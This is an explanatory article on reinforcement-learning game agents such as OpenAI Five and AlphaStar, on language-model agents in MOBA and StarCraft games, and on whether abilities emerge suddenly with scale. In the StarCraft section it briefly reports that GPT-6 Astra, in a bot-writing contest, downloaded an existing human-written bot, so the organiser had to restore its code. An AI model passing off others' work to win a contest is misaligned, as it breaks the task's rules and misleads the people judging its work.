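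### Playing with human teammates

In training, copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on a team. At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI showed that the agent could also play alongside people. In its post about the event, OpenAI called this "zero-shot transfer learning" and said it was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed the agent would need special training for it.

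OpenAI Five's ability to play alongside people is emergent in the sense that nobody trained it to do so, but there is only weak evidence of how well it did. OpenAI's post describes testers who enjoyed the games and felt supported by their computer teammates, and it quotes a commentator whose computer teammate had sacrificed its hero for hers. The post gives no win rate for mixed teams and doesn't compare them with all-human teams. The agent may have been a good teammate largely because it was a very strong player. It probably also helped that each copy of the network chose actions for only one hero.

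Good players often stand in front of creeps to slow them down, a technique called creep blocking. OpenAI had taught this to a one-against-one agent with a special reward. According to its June 2018 post, a team member then left an agent training on a two-against-two version of the game while he was on holiday, and found on his return that it had learned creep blocking without that reward. The technique helps win games, so it is part of the trained skill, but OpenAI had not expected longer training to be enough to teach it.

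### Larger batches bought time at a price

Berner and colleagues trained smaller versions of the system for about a week each to see what the large batches contributed. They calculated the speedup by dividing the number of parameter versions the baseline needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating by the number the larger batch needed.

With batches eight times larger (983,040 time steps instead of 122,880), the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times faster. Each update used about eight times as much data and computation, so reaching that rating took about 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much computation in total. The researchers estimate that for a full-sized run, the larger batch could shorten training from five months to two.

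The trade-off might improve later in training, because a rating of 175 is early in the agent's development and the speedup seemed to increase with skill. Using the same learning rate for every batch size may also have put some sizes at a disadvantage. But in the range tested, larger batches saved time without making learning more efficient, whereas for the GAN called GAT they had saved time with little extra computation.

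### Rewards, scripts and random changes

The reward function contained a lot of human knowledge about the game. A win earned each hero 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6. A hero lost a point for dying and gained 6 for every 1,000 gold it collected. OpenAI then subtracted the opposing team's average, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. As the game went on, OpenAI also reduced every reward except the one for winning, because heroes become so powerful that rewards from the last minutes would otherwise dominate the total.

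It also had to decide how far heroes should share their rewards. It controlled this with a number τ, called team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is the reward used in training. If one hero earns 6 points and the others none, that hero keeps all 6 when τ = 0, and each of the five receives 1.2 when τ = 1. Low values of τ worked better at the start, when each hero had to learn the effects of its own actions. OpenAI raised τ to 1 over the course of training.

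In the one-against-one game, an agent that learned only from wins and losses trained about ten times more slowly than one given shaped rewards, and it made little progress for a while partway through. It reached a semi-professional level, below that of OpenAI's best one-against-one agent. But the shaped rewards didn't perfectly match the goal of winning. While investigating a bug, a team member found that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero raised the agent's win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%. Berner and colleagues think training missed this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

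Hand-written rules determined which items to buy, which items a hero kept ready for use, and which abilities to improve. They also controlled the courier. OpenAI had planned to replace these rules, but left them in place when the agent reached a superhuman level.

The agent received its observations as structured data, such as the position and health of every visible unit, so it did not have to learn to interpret images. OpenAI estimated that producing images for every training game would have required many times as much computation. The agent also received all the data at once, while a person has to move around the map and click on things to gather it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in simple visual tests.

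OpenAI also varied the training games. Its first one-against-one agent, in March 2017, could beat other bots but became confused against people. It started to beat them after OpenAI randomised properties such as health, speed and starting level. For OpenAI Five, the researchers also varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster. Early versions always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so they never discovered that they had become strong enough to win. Making Roshan weak in some games solved this. Penalising heroes for leaving randomly assigned parts of the map, however, made little difference when the researchers tested it.

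OpenAI Five's only data from human games were statistics on what people usually buy, which guided the random changes to its item purchases. AlphaStar, by contrast, began by imitating human games. People who knew Dota well still wrote OpenAI Five's rules and rewards, so only the policy was learned "from scratch". Testing every choice at full scale was too expensive, and how much most of them contributed remains unmeasured.

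### Surgery and Rerun

The game and OpenAI's code kept changing during the ten months of training. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the researchers developed techniques, which they called surgery, for transferring a trained network into a new design without losing its skill.

Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + b₂. To make y longer, the researchers added random numbers to W₁ and b₁ for the new entries, and zeros to W₂:

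Ŵ₂ = [W₂ 0]

The next layer multiplies the new entries by zero, so z stays exactly the same at first. Training can then change the zeros if the new entries are useful. The same trick works for adding new observations. It didn't work for enlarging the LSTM, whose memory feeds back into itself, so the researchers instead used random numbers small enough not to harm the agent's play.

OpenAI introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of games. When it gave the agent control of buyback all at once, the agent used it badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. Over ten months, OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries. The last major one followed a game update eight days before the match against OG.

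After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and game rules. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original run's computation. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training.

The two agents used the same learning algorithm and the same size of LSTM, so most of the computation in the original run wasn't needed to reach this level of skill. Some of it went into training on older versions of the game and trying settings that didn't work. But Berner and colleagues point out that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of the first run, such as which inputs to include and when to change the learning rate. Surgery also held back the original agent, which levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached.

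This complicates OpenAI's claim that the "fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". A better training setup produced a much stronger agent with much less computation. Rerun still used a huge amount of computation for its time, more than four times as much as the version that played in early August 2018. The same OpenAI post also says that achieving and using such scale took most of the research effort, so the lab didn't regard scaling as just buying more chips.

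Rerun had an unexpected problem even with the final setup. The agent's skill declined because of an item called Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies and can end up with the enemy. Removing the item from the shop fixed this. The original agent had coped with the item, perhaps because OpenAI added it later in training, after raising team spirit to 1.

### From 17 heroes to 40

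OpenAI never extended the agent to all 117 heroes. In short training runs, increasing the pool from 17 heroes to 80 slowed learning by only about 20%. But when OpenAI trained the real agent on up to 25 heroes for several weeks, the agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes and was improving too slowly to be ready for the OG match.

One reason for the difference may be that the short experiments tested every agent with the same five heroes. They measured how much a larger pool interfered with playing those five, but not how well the agent played the others. They also covered only early training.

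Researchers at Tencent worked on the problem in Honor of Kings, a mobile game in the same genre as Dota 2, the multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that more heroes cause trouble because the number of possible matchups grows so quickly. Seventeen heroes can form about 4.9 million different pairs of teams, but 40 can form 214 billion. With 113 heroes, the number is 1.56 × 10^16, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

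Tencent's solution was a three-stage curriculum. The researchers first divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate "teacher" network on one fixed match-up in each group. They used records of human games to choose evenly matched teams. Next, they trained a single network to imitate all four teachers. Finally, that network practised with random teams drawn from all 40 heroes.

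*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this with OpenAI's approach of using random teams from the beginning, on the same 320 graphics chips and 35,000 processor cores:

| Heroes | Random teams from the start | Three-stage curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 192 hours | 144 hours |
| 40 | not finished after 480 hours | 336 hours |

After 480 hours, the 40-hero agent trained on random teams was still 400 Elo points below the target. With that gap, the weaker side would be expected to win about 9% of games. The finished agent won 40 of 42 games against professional teams. It also won 97.7% of 642,047 public games, open only to players at about the game's highest rank.

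Tencent's final network had only 17 million parameters, roughly a ninth of OpenAI Five's. With computing resources fixed, the order of training determined whether the agent learned to play 40 heroes in a reasonable time. This is good evidence that scale isn't all that matters, but it doesn't rule out that training with random teams would have worked with a larger network or a much longer run. The agent's 40 heroes were also well short of the 101 in the full game at the time.

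### General models in similar games

All these agents trained on a single game. General-purpose models can now attempt such games from written instructions, but they do much worse. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three of them in League of Legends, a game of the same genre, on 36 tasks such as reaching a certain level, buying an item or killing an enemy hero. The models received screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard while the game kept running. Two experienced players between them completed all 36 tasks.

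The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed nine of the 36 tasks (25%). In 324 attempts between them, the three models never made a required kill or helped a teammate make one, although the opponents were the game's beginner bots and most tasks had no enemy heroes. Nearly all the successes involved collecting resources or developing a hero.

Slow responses were part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds per response at its lowest reasoning setting, long enough for OpenAI Five to make 56 decisions. At the highest setting it took 16.7 seconds and completed only six tasks. But the fastest model, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash, responded in about three seconds at its lower settings and completed at most two tasks, so speed alone was not enough. Yu did not test the models with the game paused between decisions, which would have shown how much of the failure came from the delay. The models also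 had to read the screen, unlike OpenAI Five.

One way to reduce the delay is to have a slow model interpret the situation and a fast one act. *MOBA-VL* (2026) describes a system for Honor of Kings that combines a vision-language model with NitroGen, a model that produces game actions. The combined system had an average score of 45.5 on six criteria when controlling one hero against the game's own bots, compared with 37.2 for NitroGen alone. The researchers had fine-tuned both systems on the early part of the game, so this approach is also more specialised than giving a general model written instructions.

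## AlphaStar: imitation of humans followed by league training

OpenAI Five learned mostly by playing the latest version of itself, but DeepMind found that this wasn't enough for StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players and then trained in a league, where some of its opponents were trained only to find its weaknesses. DeepMind also tested many parts of the system separately, so AlphaStar provides better evidence than OpenAI Five of how much scale contributed compared with other factors.

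### Why plain self-play struggles with StarCraft II

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which players use to construct buildings, develop technology and build an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players choose one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and require different strategies. As in Dota 2, players can see only the areas near their units.

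No strategy in StarCraft II beats all the others, which is a problem for an agent that trains only against itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019), a post announcing the Grandmaster result, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each switch beats its previous strategy, but the agent ends up where it began because it forgets how to beat the earlier ones.

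New strategies are also hard to discover. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so training makes it less likely to try again. To find out that aircraft are useful, it would have to perform a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance. At each step it has about 10^26 possible actions, since an action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again.

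### Learning from 971,000 human games

DeepMind addressed the second problem by starting from human play. Blizzard, the game's developer, had released a large collection of anonymous recordings, and DeepMind used 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. For each race, it trained a network to predict the player's next action from everything the player had seen and done so far, using the same kind of loss as Image GPT.

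Vinyals and colleagues also gave the network a summary, called z, of the strategy the player went on to use. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. One network could therefore learn many strategies and play a particular one when given the matching z. In 10% of cases, the researchers left z blank so the network could also play without it.

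They then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players with ratings above 6,200. This raised its win rate against Elite, the strongest built-in bot that doesn't cheat, from 87% to 96% in games between two Protoss players. The imitation agents, which had not yet learned anything from playing, had an average rating of 3,699 on Blizzard's public servers, higher than 84% of human players.

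The design of the network greatly affected performance at this stage. A baseline network won none of its games against the Elite bot. Letting the agent choose how long to wait between actions raised its win rate to 7%, and a component for pointing at particular units raised it to 36%. A transformer to process the list of units brought it to 71%, and "scatter connections", which place information about each unit at its position on a map, brought it to 87%. None of these changes is an increase in scale in the sense used here, although some presumably added parameters.

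### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

The agents then learned by playing games, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Unlike OpenAI with Dota 2, DeepMind didn't add rewards for things like collecting resources. It also didn't discount later rewards. Instead, it used human games to guide the search in two ways.

The first was a penalty for moving away from the imitation agent. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

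D(p, q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose there are only two actions and the imitation agent (p) chooses each half the time. If the new agent (q) chooses one of them 60% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02, but at 90% it is 0.51. The divergence therefore stays small when the new agent changes its behavior slightly, but grows large when it almost stops doing something that people often do.

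The second was a reward for following a human strategy. In many games, DeepMind gave a main agent a z taken from a human game and rewarded it for matching the order of construction and the overall set of units and buildings. An agent that would otherwise have settled on ground units therefore kept practising with aircraft. Each of these two rewards was active only a quarter of the time. The agents that played against the public could choose their own strategy.

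AlphaStar also needed changes to the learning algorithm, because its games came from slightly older versions of the policy, a problem that had slowed OpenAI Five too. One new component, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), calculates the return G from step t as follows:

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁), and otherwise Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward, V is the expected result from situation s, and Q is the expected result after taking action a. As long as the agent's next action is at least as good as expected, the formula uses the actual result. At the first poor action, it replaces the rest of the game with an estimate. A well-executed attack therefore still earns credit if the agent loses through later mistakes.

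In tests against fixed opponents, the win rate was 49% with an existing correction for old data, 73% after a change to how the agent estimated expected results, and 82% with UPGO. During training only, the part of the network that estimates the expected result received information about the opponent's side of the game. Without this information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

### Main agents and exploiters

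To deal with cycles, DeepMind trained twelve agents together, all starting from the imitation agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Periodically, each agent added a frozen copy of itself, called a player, to the league.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Does it start again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
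| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past copies if it is losing too often | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always, from the imitation agent |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

An older method, fictitious self-play, chooses past opponents at random, but this wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar's main agents chose harder opponents more often. The probability that agent A would face player B was

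f(P(A beats B)) / Σ_C f(P(A beats C)), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where C runs over all the candidates and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. Take an agent that beats three old players 95%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 1, it plays 4%, 37% and 59% of these games against them respectively. If it beats a player every time, the probability of meeting that player is zero.

### How exploiters break a cycle

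Suppose StarCraft had only three strategies, rock, paper and scissors, and the main agent played rock. A main exploiter would learn paper, and the league would keep a frozen copy of it. The main agent would then switch to scissors. The exploiter would start again from the imitation agent and learn rock, and the league would keep a copy of that too. After one more round, the league would contain all three strategies, so the main agent would lose games if it forgot how to beat any of them.

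We can also work out where the main agent should end up. Let it play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and count a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Its expected scores are:

- p − s against the rock player
- s − r against the paper player
- r − p against the scissors player

The agent's scores against the three players always add up to zero. If it faced them equally often, every mixture would have the same average score, and training would not favor any of them. But an agent that plays rock half the time and the others a quarter each scores 0 against rock, −¼ against paper and ¼ against scissors. Choosing hard opponents more often gives it extra games against paper, so it learns to play less rock and more scissors. It has no losing match-up only when it plays each strategy a third of the time.

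In a game this simple, the main agent's old copies would soon supply all three strategies. In StarCraft, a counter-strategy may take billions of steps to learn, and a main agent that has to beat every opponent may never develop it. A main exploiter trains only to beat the main agents, so it can use a strategy that would lose to most other players.

The finished league contained many such cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted only those in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3 million that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they seem to have improved overall instead of cycling through the same strategies.

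### The training run and its results

The twelve agents trained for 44 days on 384 of Google's TPU chips, 32 per agent. Half the chips computed actions and half updated the networks. Each agent played about 16,000 games at once. By the end, the league had almost 900 players. The networks had 139 million parameters, slightly fewer than OpenAI Five's, only 55 million of which were needed to play.

DeepMind tested the agents on Blizzard's European servers in the summer of 2019, using anonymous accounts and opponents who had agreed that they might meet an AI. These are the ratings of the imitation agents and the final agents:

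| Race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Wins in the last 30 games | Share of ranked players below the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

The agents kept improving with longer league training. On average, they were in the top 0.5% of players after 27 days and the top 0.15% after 44 days. The final agents had still not passed the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who had joined the project, and got a rating of 6,334. By their formula, the Protoss agent would be expected to win about 46% of games against a player with that rating.

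The test was also slightly easier than the full game. Blizzard had changed the set of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind played on the four that AlphaStar had already trained on. Human players could also exclude up to three maps.

### What the ablations show about scale

Vinyals and colleagues used a series of smaller training runs to measure what each ingredient contributed. In the ratings below, a bot that never acts scores 0. Each row from the third onwards adds one ingredient to the row above.

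| Training | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| Penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| Strategy summaries (z) from human games | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

The agent that learned without human data was worse than the game's "Very Easy" bot, which scored 418. Imitation alone produced a better player than the Elite bot, which scored 603. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the score by only 84 points, but adding the penalty and the strategy summaries as well brought the gain to 604 points. Human games therefore gave the agents a starting point and also kept them from settling too early on a few strategies.

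These experiments were small, using one map and only Protoss against Protoss. The runs stopped after 10 billion steps, whereas each agent in the full league processed about 190 billion, an estimate based on its average speed. A longer run without human data might have done much better, and so might an agent with shaped rewards, which OpenAI Five used to succeed without imitating anyone. In its October post, DeepMind claimed more than these experiments show when it described "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

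The last two rows are partly a result of scale, since exploiters are extra agents that need their own computation. But the exploiters also reduced the weaknesses of the league as a whole. Vinyals and colleagues estimated how well each league would do against the others if both sides chose the best mixture of their players. The score was 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

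The size of the Elo gains is harder to interpret. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their internal ratings uses e (about 2.72) where the usual Elo formula uses 10. If they used it here, the 284-point gain from exploiters corresponds to winning 67% of games, rather than the 84% that the usual formula gives.

Plain self-play did surprisingly well in the same experiments, scoring 1,519, only 21 points less than the mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. Fictitious self-play scored 1,143. But agents trained with plain self-play tended to forget how to beat some of their past versions. Their lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. An average rating can hide this sort of weakness, which a human opponent could exploit.

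None of these experiments compared networks of different sizes. One run left out human data, but none tested a smaller or larger collection of human games. The results show that human data and exploiters had large effects in short training runs. They do not show to what extent more computation could have replaced either.

### Were the matches fair?

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018. It beat TLO, who normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss, 5–0, and then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's best Protoss players, by the same score. This early version played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. It could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see different areas.

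DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that first presented the system, reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that the agent had won the matches through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

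Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, examined these bursts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019). He found that MaNa was fastest early in the second game, when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where every action mattered. In each of its wins over MaNa, it reached almost 500 actions a minute or more for at least five seconds of fighting. Professionals in 15 other games usually peaked at 200 to 350 in battle. Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, so the figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to support the view that speed affected the results.

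DeepMind changed the rules AlphaStar played under before the public matches. The new version had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It reacted about 110 milliseconds after seeing something, but because it decided in advance when to look next, it could take longer to notice a sudden attack. Its average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than that of its human opponents, but its peak rate was much lower than theirs.

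A small experiment also suggests that the final design didn't depend on speed. Halving the action limit lowered the test rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392, perhaps because the agent then concentrated on controlling individual units and learned fewer strategies. The camera was a handicap, however, as imitation agents beat the Elite bot in 96% of games without it and 87% with it.

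AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select any group of its units wherever they were, and it received exact data that people have to work out or remember, such as upgrades to an enemy's armour. TLO said the new version felt fair and its control was not superhuman, but he also co-wrote the paper. On balance, the public matches are much better evidence of strategic skill than the 5–0 victories.

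### How people beat AlphaStar

In a live match in January 2019, MaNa defeated a version of AlphaStar that used a camera and had trained for only seven days. He had found a way to attack that made it manage its army badly. Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training were the main causes, but could not rule out that the versions that had beaten MaNa had the same weakness.

The final agents lost 29 of their 90 public games. Players shared recordings of earlier games against accounts they believed to be AlphaStar, and Korzekwa describes some of the agent's mistakes. It trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous passage, and stuck to tactics that were clearly failing. One of the winners was Lowko, a Dutch commentator who played in the league below Grandmaster.

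These people usually played AlphaStar only once, without knowing it was their opponent. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such matches "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They found that the main agents became better at beating 17 strategies kept out of training, such as attacking early with flying units, and that the exploiters had less success as training went on. But all these opponents were AI agents that had started by imitating people. A person who could play the same agent fifty times might find a strategy that no exploiter had tried, as researchers later did with Go programs.

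DeepMind had difficulty keeping AlphaStar's accounts secret. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, so DeepMind had to start switching accounts. Dave Churchill, a researcher who had reviewed the AlphaStar paper, told the magazine that the agent was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies and that StarCraft was "nowhere near being 'solved'".

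### StarCraft II after AlphaStar

In *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), DeepMind tested how well an agent could play if it learned only from the human recordings and never practised. This method, called offline reinforcement learning, differs from imitation because it also uses the results of the games to learn which human actions were worth copying. The best agent won 90% of its games against the original imitation agent, so the recordings contained a good deal that the imitation agent had not learned.

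More recent work mostly uses language models that were not trained specifically for StarCraft. TextStarCraft II, a 2024 system, describes the game in words and lets a model choose general orders such as "build a factory". Researchers usually test these agents against the game's ten built-in bots. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists Elite as level 7 and the bots above it as cheating, for example by seeing the whole map. AlphaStar's imitation agent could already beat Elite almost every time in 2019.

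*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games at level 5 with the TextStarCraft II approach. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026), a language-model agent predicts the consequences of a plan and then revises the plan, which raised win rates by 30% at levels 5 and 7 and by 15% at level 6. Some tests make the task easier by removing the time pressure. For example, *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model generates its response.

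Ma and colleagues kept the game running. In their system, GPT-6 Astra sets goals from time to time, and a small, fast model called JEV picks the next order from a list in about 0.4 seconds. The system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, at an average cost of $3.71 per game. It lost its only game at level 8.

JEV without a planner failed to beat even level 2 within 20 minutes. It never built a second base, because the option appeared only when it had enough money, and it kept spending the money on cheaper things. GPT-6 solved this by setting resources aside. The researchers improved other parts of the system at the same time, so planning may not account for the whole difference.

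The system still depends heavily on hand-written code, which decides where to put buildings and how to carry out each order. When it had to control individual units in 105 small battles, it won only seven. Unlike AlphaStar's agents, it also doesn't improve with practice. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes the same gap in earlier language-model agents for the game, which had no structured way to learn from their own matches.

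Language models can also write programs that play StarCraft. The StarSkirmish benchmark gives them an hour to write a bot for the older game, StarCraft: Brood War. Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared second place, behind the best human-written bot. In a longer contest, Astra downloaded Stardust, a strong bot that a programmer had written in 2020, and the organiser had to restore Astra's earlier code. Astra's bot then beat all the other leading bots but had yet to defeat Pluto, also written by a person.

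## Whether new abilities appear suddenly or gradually

OpenAI Five won three of its eight games against strong teams in August 2018, and all twelve from October onwards. A modest, steady improvement can produce a record like this, even though it looks like a sudden leap. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether language models gain abilities suddenly or gradually, and part of that dispute is a matter of arithmetic.

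### How all-or-nothing scores create jumps

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size. One example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model independently gets each of a task's ten steps right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts, its chance of success is p^10.

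| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of full success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect. If the model's true success rate is 0.1%, it will fail every question on a 100-question test about 90% of the time and seem to lack the ability.

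*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If an answer has three equally difficult digits, these scores correspond to getting each digit right 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. For every tenfold increase in size, accuracy per digit rose by about 64 percentage points between the first two models and 44 between the last two. By this rough measure, progress was faster before the apparent jump from 8% to 80%.

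Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more careful version of this check on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time) were wrong, rather than how many answers were fully correct, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still counted only fully correct answers but added more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance.

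They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had reported there. One requires the answer to match a target exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

A multiple-choice question has only one step, but it can still produce a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. Suppose a model's underlying score on a question is

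z = a · log s + b

where s is its scale, and the model passes if z is above a threshold τ. The score rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the result changes from 0 to 1 at a single point. A real test averages over many questions, though. If they differ a lot in difficulty, the model passes them at different scales and the average rises gradually, so this explanation works best for tests whose questions are about equally hard.

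Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created apparent jumps in ability. They trained small networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy rose gradually with network size. When they gave credit only for several correct answers in a row, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abrupt transitions in vision models.

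Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some reported emergent abilities are a product of the analysis, but they don't claim that language models can't have any. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the choice of metric makes some abilities look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the correct answers rose with model size while accuracy stayed flat. But they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise. A score that gives no partial credit can also be the one that matters in practice, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

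### The same effect in games

A win is an all-or-nothing score too. On OpenAI's TrueSkill scale, a lead of 8.3 points means an 80% chance of winning, or odds of four to one. A logistic curve through that point gives

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 4^(−d/8.3))

where d is the agent's lead in points. TrueSkill itself uses a slightly different curve, so the results are approximate. They also assume that the games in a match are independent.

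| Agent's lead | Chance of winning a game | Chance of winning a best-of-three match |
|---|---|---|
| −16.6 | 6% | 1% |
| −8.3 | 20% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 8.3 | 80% | 90% |
| 16.6 | 94% | 99% |

An agent that improves at a constant rate therefore goes from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory as its rating rises by 33 points. That is a small part of the scale, since the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254.

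OpenAI Five won three of its eight games in August, which implies a rating about 3 points below its opponents'. With a lead of 16.6 points, it would win twelve games in a row about half the time, so a gain of around 20 points could explain the change. These results are not evidence of a sudden jump in ability, though the true gain may have been quite different because the opponents varied in strength and OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM in between.

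### Thresholds in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared each model's scores on 12 tests with its training loss instead of its size.

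On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues suggest these four tests have a threshold because they are harder.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with continuous scores. The probability that a model gave to the right answer also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones:

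Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. With four options, a model that gives 100% to a random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives 25% to each option scores 0.75. Neither model does better than chance, but the second has half the Brier score because it is less overconfident.

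This weakens one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which the jumps in performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score. Some of LaMDA's gradual progress may only reflect the models becoming less overconfident.

If the threshold depends on loss, a small model can cross it with enough good training data. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, did better on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and took less computation to train. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that models of different sizes, apart from the smallest, learned to recall and continue an earlier sequence at about the same loss. Image GPT didn't fit this pattern, because its larger versions had better features than the smaller ones at the same loss.

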